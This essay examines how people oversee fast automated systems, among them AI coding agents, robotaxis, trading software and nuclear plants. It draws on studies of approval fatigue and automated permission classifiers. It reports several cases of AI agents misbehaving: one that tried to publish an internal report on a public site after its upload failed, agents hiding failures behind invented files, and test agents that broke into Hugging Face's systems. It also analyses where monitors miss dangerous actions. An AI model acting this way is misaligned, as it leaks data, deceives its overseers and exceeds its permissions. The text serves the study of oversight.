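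The case also weakens the assurance that a car will reject bad advice. A car can most easily reject advice on questions it could have resolved without help. The software sent a query about the bus because it had not resolved the question, so it had little basis for overruling the answer.

A quick answer frees the assistant for the next car, so it shortens interaction time and raises fan-out even when it is wrong. A company could require two assistants to agree, as European law does for biometric matches. In the invented example, a second 20-second check on every request would raise the load on an ordinary day from under half of capacity to about 95%. Checking only the requests about school buses would add far less work, and the company could identify those requests from the car's question. But two people looking at the same unclear picture could still make the same mistake.

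## Reviewing software agents that act faster than they can be read

Waymo's cars occasionally send questions to their remote assistants. A single software agent can send its supervisor hundreds of questions a day, and the right answer to each may depend on what the agent has done since the previous question.

### What the reviewer has to work out

A software agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug makes a plan, uses tools to open and edit files and run commands, then reads the results and decides what to do next. It may ask permission before some of these actions, and it leaves a log. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked permission by default before every command and file change, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

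A reviewer can read a request in a few seconds, but judging it takes longer because the text of a command rarely settles whether running it is safe. A command that discards all unsaved changes is harmless if the changes are a failed experiment, but it can destroy a day's work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that sending code to an online repository can be routine or a serious leak, depending on whether the repository is private or public. The reviewer therefore has to work out what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done and what state the files are in.

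That context changes as the agent works. At Anthropic, an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. A person who had approved the first upload and gone back to other work might have mistaken the second request for a retry.

Even when an agent waits as long as necessary for approval, the time condition can fail because the reviewer's working day is limited. If she gets 200 requests a day and spends two minutes on each, enough to look at the files concerned, she needs six hours and 40 minutes. At three seconds each, she needs ten minutes. Most people use an agent to save time, so they have a strong reason to spend only three seconds on each request.

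### Whether supervising wears down the supervisor

People who face one approval request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, which developers call approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because the way companies now design agents also erodes the abilities that supervision requires.

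They argue that the user of an agent has to judge its steps, foresee their consequences and keep track of a plan that may change, all while doing her own work. The agent produces its reasoning, tool calls and results faster than she can read them, and she may be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why it chose a particular tool, so she falls back on shortcuts. They cite a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

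Mitchell and colleagues argue that, over months, she also loses the skill she would need to do better. They draw on Bainbridge, on Endsley and Kiris's experiment, and on newer studies of people who work with AI. One, an observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies, raised concern that they lose skill after working with AI. Another recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used a language model. Shen and Tamkin's randomised experiments provide firmer evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that developers in these experiments who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

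Most people in these studies were using AI to do a task, not supervising an agent, so the studies are better evidence that relying on AI can weaken skills than that supervising it does. The paper also combines fatigue with skill loss, which needs a different remedy. A tired reviewer recovers with a break, but one who has lost programming skill needs to practise without the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training could make later versions of an agent harder to supervise. Companies often train and evaluate agents on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever comes with a fluent, confident summary, training may reward agents for producing such summaries. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

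Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for habits to catch up. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that these are necessary, but say that explanations can be wrong and that a tired person may not examine them. The third is that well-aligned agents will not need supervision. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that agents trained on people's preferences inherit those people's weaknesses.

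Their reply about adaptation is the least secure, because there is some evidence that users do adapt.

### What users do with permission requests

Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models and published the results in February 2026. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions the figure was over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times, according to jc-aiwiki, a site of notes on AI research. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's stopping.)

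Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, as CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* describes. That may be a sensible use of limited attention. Anthropic cautioned, in a passage reproduced by The Greek Courier (2026), that part of the change may be users adjusting the cautious default settings to suit themselves. A user who has switched off approval requests can refuse an action only by interrupting, so a higher rate of interruption does not show that she catches more mistakes.

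In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. This rate alone shows little about how well users review requests, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. The important measure is how many of the dangerous requests users refuse.

Anthropic commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a practice environment. Once in each session, an approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The decline looks like fatigue or growing complacency, although testers who reached 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

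The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have suspected that nothing bad would happen, but they knew they were being evaluated, which would tend to make people more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most permission requests with an automated check. Even if people working on real projects stopped dangerous commands at several times the 13.6% rate, most would still get through.

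### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Developers have a second chance to catch an agent's mistakes when they review its finished code before adding it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this review process at a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

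Output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. Total changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. The changes also became longer.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
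| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Software reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, because the total tripled while the unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have absorbed the extra work by approving without comment, though their only reason to hurry was to avoid keeping colleagues waiting.

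The expected harm did not appear. Developers later had to reverse a slightly smaller proportion of changes, and AI-written changes did not lead to more bug fixes soon afterwards. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers were good. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and the long-term burden of code that is hard to maintain. They also found that a change written by AI drew about 9% more human comments than a comparable one by the same author and took about 20% longer from first review to completion, which is hard to reconcile with reviewers approving AI code without scrutiny.

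In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths of their experience. Over the same seven months, approval of code written by people in the same projects went down, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved during that time, approving more and commenting less was the right response.

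### Seventy thousand messages

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds per item, a person would need about 580 hours, or 73 eight-hour days, to review them all once.

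Even that is optimistic, because a message between two agents may make sense only to someone who has read the ones before it. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI. At eight hours a day, they had 144 hours between them, enough to read about a quarter of the traffic at that pace if they did nothing else.

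OpenAI's later account dates the attack to 11 to 13 July, although an early timeline in Fortune (2026) has it starting on 9 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it had been affected by a problem OpenAI was investigating, and realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had carried it out. Reading speed may not explain the delay, since someone first has to know which log to open, but a person who started reading the log on 11 July and never slept would not have finished until early August.

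### Asking less often

One remedy is to ask for approval less often and choose more carefully when to ask. A reviewer can spend ten minutes on each of ten decisions in the time it takes to spend 30 seconds on each of 200. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) suggests choosing which decisions need a person based on how serious the consequences are, whether they can be undone, how urgent the action is, how easily software can verify it and whether an attacker might be interfering.

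Users seem to think harder about larger decisions. Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. However, people may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, and Anthropic did not report whether they spot more dangers in plans. The fall in the testers' catch rate from 17% to 5% is better evidence that asking less often would help.

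With fewer checks, a mistake can affect more of the work before anyone sees it. Developers in the Dhanorkar study tended to forget that the agent may depart from the plan the user approved. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the agent finish a logical unit of work and present it all at once so the reviewer can see how the parts fit together, but a large batch also makes it easier for the reviewer to skim instead of reading closely.

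### Summaries that restore the context

A developer who returns to an agent after an hour has to work out what has happened, much like a driver who looks up from a film. A summary of what the agent has done, what has changed and what it now needs from her could save her minutes of searching through the log, but most of the evidence on such summaries is about how they mislead.

The model that did the work usually writes the summary of it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach, and other work in which people took fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. Software can compare a summary with the log of actions and flag false statements. It is harder to detect when an accurate summary leaves out an important fact.

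A summary that recommends approval also influences the reviewer. Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that people rely less blindly on AI advice if the design makes them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the machine's. Such designs use up some of the time the summary saved, and users may like them less.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people instead. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research, and those responsible would have to explain it without AI assistance. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This would catch people who had approved summaries without understanding the work, and auditing only a sample would limit the effort required. The paper gives evidence that review is becoming less thorough in open-source AI projects, where comments per line of code have fallen as output has grown, but it doesn't report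 a trial of the audits. Teams could also learn to prepare for the audits.

### Software that watches software

Anthropic has gone furthest with automated monitors. Since August 2026, "auto mode" has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, a second program checks each action and blocks any it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

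In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm.

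Other tests gave less favorable results. In a set of deliberately hostile cases from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate significantly above the 17% Anthropic had reported for real use.

Along with that 17% miss rate, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. The classifier would block 83 of the dangerous actions and about 400 safe ones. If it passed every block to a human reviewer, she would see about 480 requests instead of 100,000. About one in six would be dangerous, so each request would be far more worth her attention. But like Waymo's remote assistants, she would never see the 17 dangerous actions the classifier missed,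 and she would review the blocked ones without having followed the agent's work.

People also cannot easily catch what the monitor misses. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and Anthropic's figures imply that the testers missed 110 of those too. Human review of those 116 would therefore have caught only six more, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A more basic worry is that a monitor built from a similar model may share the agent's mistakes. Ghanem sets out the mathematics. For a given task, let b be the probability that the agent makes a dangerous mistake and t the probability that the monitor misses it. The average rate at which mistakes escape both is then

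average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the monitor tends to miss more mistakes on the tasks where the agent errs more often. Suppose the agent errs on 1% of tasks and the monitor's miss rate averages 10% across all tasks. If the two rates are unrelated, one task in a thousand ends in an undetected mistake. But suppose all the agent's mistakes fall in a difficult 5% of tasks, where it errs 20% of the time and the monitor misses 60% of mistakes. Six tasks in a thousand then end in an undetected mistake, even though both averages can stay the same.

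The experiment with paid testers could not reveal this problem, because the dangerous commands were planted rather than the agent's own mistakes. Ghanem cites research that found language models' errors become more alike as the models improve, but notes that nobody has directly measured the effect across models that write, defend and test the same software. People make similar mistakes too. In a well-known experiment, 27 programs written independently by people failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Adding a different kind of check, such as a mathematical proof or a fixed rule, helps with the faults it covers.

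### Limits set in advance

A fixed limit takes no time to apply, however fast the agent works. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, describe "bounded deployment", in which operators give a system narrow permissions, isolate it from other systems and make sure they can reverse what it does. An agent without the password to a database cannot delete it, whether or not anyone is reading the log. Reversible actions also leave time for a later review. (A delay before an irreversible action can do something similar.)

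Limits work only if they hold and people leave them in place. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test and should never have reached another company's systems. Users also remove limits that annoy them. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. It also found that nearly half of command-line users have written rules that allow almost any command. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules. It also blocks some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, unless the user leaves auto mode or runs the command herself.

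Whoever sets limits on an agent has to guess what situations it will face. A rule against publishing files would have stopped the agent that tried to post an internal report on a public site, but it would also stop an agent whose job is to publish the company's documentation. If the designer allows publishing for that job, the rule no longer protects a confidential page that someone has put in the wrong folder. Restoring the folder from a backup would not undo the leak once outsiders had copied the page.

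## Slowing the system so that a person can keep up

Designers who cannot make a human monitor react faster can sometimes give her more time. Stock exchanges do this by halting trading. Nuclear plants rely on automatic systems to keep the reactor safe during the first part of an accident, and carmakers limit where and how fast a car may drive itself.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, reconstructs the crash. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies), worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target sales of 9% of the volume traded in the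 previous minute, whatever the price.

Much of the high volume that afternoon came from high-speed trading firms passing the same contracts back and forth, so it did not mean, as it usually does, that there were plenty of buyers. As these firms traded more, the program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep what they bought.

The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange CME stopped trading in it for five seconds. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once a price falls to a set level, so one fall in price can set off another. The safeguard exists to interrupt such chains. IFM (2011), a financial education institute, explains that traders can enter, change or cancel orders during such a pause, but no trades go through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

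A five-second pause is too short for anyone to work out why a market is falling, but it could still help because it interrupted the automatic selling and let new offers to buy arrive. One crash isn't enough to tell how much of the recovery was due to the pause. FIA, a futures industry association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, while the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, attributes the recovery to longer-term investors who eventually bought. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news. People would then need time to judge the news.

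Individual shares had no such pause, and many hit their lowest prices after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically so that staff could check whether the prices were real. This gave each firm time to think, but so many withdrew that almost nobody was left to trade with, and some shares sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from their level moments earlier.

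### How exchanges pause trading now

US exchanges now pause individual shares too. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page for investors, describes a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, 5% either side for some shares and wider for others. No trades are allowed outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The pause applies to every US market that trades the share, and the exchange that lists it can add another five minutes, according to FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*. A momentary error can be corrected within the 15 seconds, and the five minutes give people time to assess anything that lasts longer.

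Other circuit breakers stop the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 pm. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These breakers halted the market on four days in March 2020, according to the broker TD Ameritrade.

South Korea also has a rule that slows only computerized trading. If an index of share futures is down at least 5% for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading for five minutes while other trading continues. The exchange did so on 23 November 2026 for the second session in a row, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

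The exchange had stopped all share trading for 20 minutes on 6 November, when the main index fell more than 8% just after the market opened. That was its tenth full halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The index fell as much as 8.7% that day and closed 6.02% down, according to IBTimes Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*. Investors were worried about spending on artificial intelligence. A pause can give buyers time to return, as it may have done in 2010, but it cannot reverse a fall that reflects what investors now think the shares are worth.

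### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A market-wide circuit breaker may not help when one firm's software goes wrong. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how, on 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of the system that sent its orders to the exchanges. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that switched the old code on. The old code split each customer's order into smaller ones. It should have stopped sending them once the customer's order was complete, but Knight had since moved the function that counted completed trades, so it kept sending them. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.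 Knight ultimately lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior employees saw large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The limit also did not stop new orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop tied to that limit could have acted within about a second.

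Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The staff could have disconnected the system before they understood the fault. An agreed rule for stopping would have saved most of the time needed to understand the problem and decide what to do, and an automatic stop would not have depended on a person at all.

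The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders above pre-set financial limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under that rule (SEC, 2013). In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale drew the lesson that brokers should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately.

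Such a "kill switch" cannot undo completed trades. If Knight's staff had pressed one after ten minutes, the firm would still have had to sell everything it had bought by then. A limit that blocks the orders beforehand avoids that problem.

### The first half hour of a nuclear accident

Shutting down a nuclear reactor does not give its operators unlimited time to respond. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel at first still produces about 6% as much heat as it did at full power, and it can melt without cooling. Automatic systems therefore have to keep the fuel cool while the operators work out what has gone wrong.

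The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, says in *Early initiation of safety systems* that a plant should stay within safe limits for approximately 30 minutes without relying on operators to start, adjust or switch off a safety system. The 30 minutes start when the instruments first show that the plant needs protection. Germany has a similar 30-minute rule, and licence applicants in South Korea make the same assumption for many accidents.

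Engineers say such a rule gives operators no "credit" for that period. Operators may still act, but the safety analysis must show an acceptable result even if they do nothing. They therefore do not need to act in a hurry, but they can still make a hurried mistake. At Three Mile Island in 1979, automatic pumps began sending extra cooling water into the reactor about two minutes into the accident. Operators misread the state of the plant and cut the flow a few minutes later, and part of the core melted.

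American practice developed differently. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the question in 1978, existing plants relied on operators for some early responses. The NRC's *Item B-17* gives the example of reactors where operators had to manually switch the emergency cooling from injecting water to recirculating it after a pipe break. The size of the break determined how much time they had.

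The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), a standard known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets out how to decide whether operators may perform an action or an automatic system must do it. Under the 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, designers calculate one interval for diagnosis and another for carrying out the action. Suppose a designer has to allow 20 minutes for diagnosis and one minute for each of five switches, for a total of 25 minutes. If the plant needs the action within 22 minutes, the designer has to automate it or change the plant.

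Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory gathered evidence for such criteria. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, by Beare, Crowe and colleagues, reported the first exercises in a simulator of one type of reactor. A later Oak Ridge report, *Safety-related operator actions*, used a computer model to combine data from simulators, real events and task analyses. The model predicted the whole range of times that operators might take to complete an action correctly, which a designer can use to estimate how often they would be too late. The British figure of 30 minutes looks more like a cautious round number than the result of such a calculation.

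Both systems allow exceptions. The British guidance considers actions that operators may take within the 30 minutes. The 1994 American standard allows exceptions based on performance data and on how the criteria affect plant safety. For example, tests might show that crews reliably finish an action sooner than the standard assumes, or adding automation might create a hazard if a valve or pump could operate when it shouldn't. ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the next edition, covers validating and tracking the times as well as calculating them. That matters because a time measured with one control room and crew may no longer hold after either changes.

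The UN regulation gives a driver 10 seconds to take back control of a Level 3 car, while a British reactor operator gets 30 minutes. The difference comes from what the automation can do in the meantime. Engineers can work through a list of possible reactor accidents and build pumps, valves and water tanks to deal with them, but a car's automation has to keep assessing how other people are behaving.

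### Lower speeds, smaller areas and longer waits

Designers can also limit the machine before anything goes wrong. Lower speed gives a driver more time to react because the car takes longer to reach a hazard and needs less time to stop. In the earlier example of a hazard that appears 100 metres ahead on a dry road, halving the speed to 55 km/h gives the driver about 5.5 seconds before she must brake, five times as long. To give her 10 seconds, the car would have to travel at about 34 km/h, which is too slow for a motorway.

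Restricting where a machine operates keeps it away from situations that change too fast. A delivery robot that stays on a quiet campus will meet few fast cars, and a drone that flies only over empty fields can usually land if it cannot interpret its surroundings. But the machine has to detect when it is about to leave the permitted area or conditions. The situation can also change within those limits, as it did when the power went out in San Francisco while robotaxis were operating inside their mapped area.

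A machine can also work at full speed and wait only before irreversible actions. A program might move files to a holding folder for 30 days before erasing them, or prepare a payment and release it the next morning. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay gives the bank time to contact the customer, who may be under pressure from the fraudster to act at once.

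A waiting period helps only if someone checks during it. If a reviewer looks once a day, a 24-hour wait gives her a chance to stop every action, but a one-hour wait gives her that chance for only about one in 24. A delay can also hold up the correction of a mistake. In September 2021, a faulty update caused Compound, an automated lending service, to give away too much of its digital currency. The developers knew about the fault but couldn't repair it right away, with tens of millions of dollars at risk, because every update had to go through a process that took about seven days and was meant to protect users from sudden changes.

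### When stopping does harm

Some processes, such as an aircraft's flight or a missile's approach, cannot be paused. In these cases, designers can only provide better warning so that the operator can start responding earlier, or use automation to keep the system stable, as an autopilot does while the crew look for a fault.

Other systems can stop, but stopping is not safe everywhere. The stalled robotaxis blocked fire engines, and a car that stops in a traffic lane after an unanswered takeover request may cause a crash. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each situation.

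Even a market halt can cause damage, because traders who expect it may rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market early on two of the first four trading days. On the second of those days, prices reached the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator then suspended the system. The closeness of the two limits probably encouraged the rush to sell, though shares were already under pressure.

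Slowing only part of a connected system can move the problem to the other parts. During the 2010 flash crash, a mechanism at the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved sharply, while other exchanges kept trading at full speed. Regulators at first suspected that this mismatch had made the crash worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*, but their final report did not find it a dominant factor.

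### When a rival does not slow down

Competition can make slowing down impractical even when it would be safe. Suppose two trading firms each earn $10 million a year if both have a person approve every trade. If only one removes the approval step, it reaches the best prices first and earns $15 million, while its rival earns $2 million. If both remove it, costly errors and spending on faster equipment cut their earnings to $7 million each. Each firm earns more by removing the approval step whatever the other does, so both remove it and earn $7 million instead of $10 million.

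If only one firm slows its trading, the others will still trade fast, and the slower firm may go out of business, leaving the market to firms that worry less about mistakes. The losses from being slow are also certain and immediate, while the accident that a person might have prevented may never happen. In war, the side that waits for a person's approval may lose lives or territory that it cannot recover.

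Real markets show some of this pressure. The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim studied brief price differences between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. As competition made traders faster, the typical opportunity to profit shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, which is too short for a person to act on. The profit on each opportunity stayed about the same.

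One response is to slow all competitors at once. A US trading pause does not put a careful exchange at a disadvantage, because every other market has to observe it. After the 2010 crash, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to make other markets adopt brief pauses like its own. CME had an interest in its rivals adopting its approach, but its request also shows that a company that has accepted a safeguard may want a rule that binds its competitors.

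A rule that applies to every firm can also reduce the advantage of being faster. Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry them all out at a single price. A firm that was a thousandth of a second faster would then rarely gain anything. This would end the race for speed, but a tenth of a second is still far too short for a person to approve each trade.

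Some safeguards slow a firm so little that it should want them whatever its rivals do. An automatic limit delays orders by a tiny amount and stops them only when something seems wrong, whereas a person who approves every trade slows the firm all day. Knight was fast, but it lost more than $460 million in one morning and merged with another trading company less than a year later. Competition is therefore a much stronger reason to reject routine human approval than to reject automatic stops.

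Common rules need someone who can see whether people obey them. An exchange can do this because it handles every order, and it can stop all its traders at once. No one can do the same for hostile states, and neither side can easily check whether the other's weapons wait for a person's decision. But an army that has only seconds to stop a missile may still have hours to decide whether to bomb a building, and the enemy's speed does not justify rushing that decision.

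## When the machine should act without waiting

When nobody can slow a situation down, designers can let the machine act before the person has decided what to do. Inagaki and Sheridan call this machine-initiated trading of authority, in which the machine determines whether and when to take control from the person. Some cars, combat aircraft and air-defence weapons already work this way. This arrangement conflicts with the principle, which many aviation specialists treat as basic, that a person must always have final authority over the automation.

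### Why aviation gives people the final say

US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority on how it operates. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a report for NASA, Billings (1991) looked for ways to make automation as useful as possible to pilots while preserving that authority. HindSight, a magazine on air traffic safety, later restated his principles for controllers, who must remain in command because they are responsible for keeping aircraft apart. To command, they must be actively involved, know what is going on and be able to monitor the automation, which therefore has to behave predictably.

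The principle rests partly on fairness, since someone who has to answer for the outcome should have the power to change it. Amy Pritchett argues in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* that people can hand authority to a machine but not responsibility for a safe outcome. The principle also has a practical basis, because no machine or designer can foresee everything that might happen in a complex environment, according to the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), so someone with experience and judgement has to deal with what they didn't foresee.

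Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, adds that computers fail, so if a computer can decide for itself when to take control, the operator may have to watch it constantly on top of doing her own work.

Inagaki uses a ten-level scale of automation to show where human authority ends. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, it gives her a limited time to veto the action before going ahead, and at level 7 it acts first and tells her afterwards. Inagaki considers the principle of human authority broken from level 6 upwards. Even with a veto, a person who can't decide in time has the decision made for her by the computer.

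Even so, he doubts that a person should have the final say in every case. He quotes a 1988 argument by Rouse, an engineer who worked on computer aids for pilots, that people have the least attention to spare for a machine when they most need its help. Someone who had time to instruct and supervise the aid could probably do the job without it.

The experiments Inagaki reviews support Rouse under some conditions. In one experiment, people who chose when to automate a task managed their other work more efficiently. In another, leaving the choice to people seemed to work less well when their workload could rise suddenly. Tired people were also less likely to switch on automation they were supposed to use. The final-authority principle therefore looks sounder for steady work than for sudden emergencies.

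Road law has a similar principle. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if this means the human must always be in control, a car may not brake by itself. (Later amendments to the convention made room for automated systems.)

### Warning the driver or braking for her

Inagaki and Sheridan tested the principle with a probability model of a driver and a computer. The driver may fail to do something the situation requires, such as braking when the car ahead brakes hard. She may also be about to do something the situation rules out, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is coming up from behind. In either case, the computer can warn her ("support by warning") or intervene itself ("support by action").

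A computer that never made mistakes should intervene, because people sometimes ignore warnings and always take time to respond to them. In the model, therefore, the computer can be wrong about both the traffic and the driver. In the braking case, the computer first checks whether the traffic is dangerous. If it finds danger, it checks whether the driver is already braking, and intervenes only if she seems not to be.

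The formulas use these symbols, with quotation marks for what the computer believes:

- U means that the situation really is unsafe, and S that it is safe.
- NA means that the driver is taking no action, and A that she is acting.
- P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer judges the situation unsafe when it is unsafe.
- P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it judges the driver inactive when she is inactive.
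- P(IA|warning) is the probability that the driver initiates the necessary action when she gets a warning.

If the situation is unsafe and the driver is doing nothing, a warning prevents the accident with probability

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

Automatic braking prevents it with probability

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Suppose the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 99% of inactive drivers, and drivers respond properly to 70% of warnings. These figures are only illustrative. A warning then prevents 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.66 of the accidents, and automatic braking prevents 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. Braking can never do worse on this measure, because it doesn't depend on the driver. (The model assumes that the brakes always work and are enough to avoid the crash.)

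The computer may also brake when the driver is already braking. This should be rare, because a car can easily detect whether someone is pressing the pedal, and the driver may notice only that the car slows harder than she expected. Detecting a danger that doesn't exist is more serious. A false warning annoys the driver and makes her trust the system less, but unnecessary braking can cause the car behind to hit her.

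### Rare dangers and needless braking

The formulas apply once a danger exists. Inagaki and Sheridan also give the probability of a false intervention in a safe situation, but they don't account for how much more common safe situations are. For nearly all of a normal journey, the driver isn't braking and doesn't need to.

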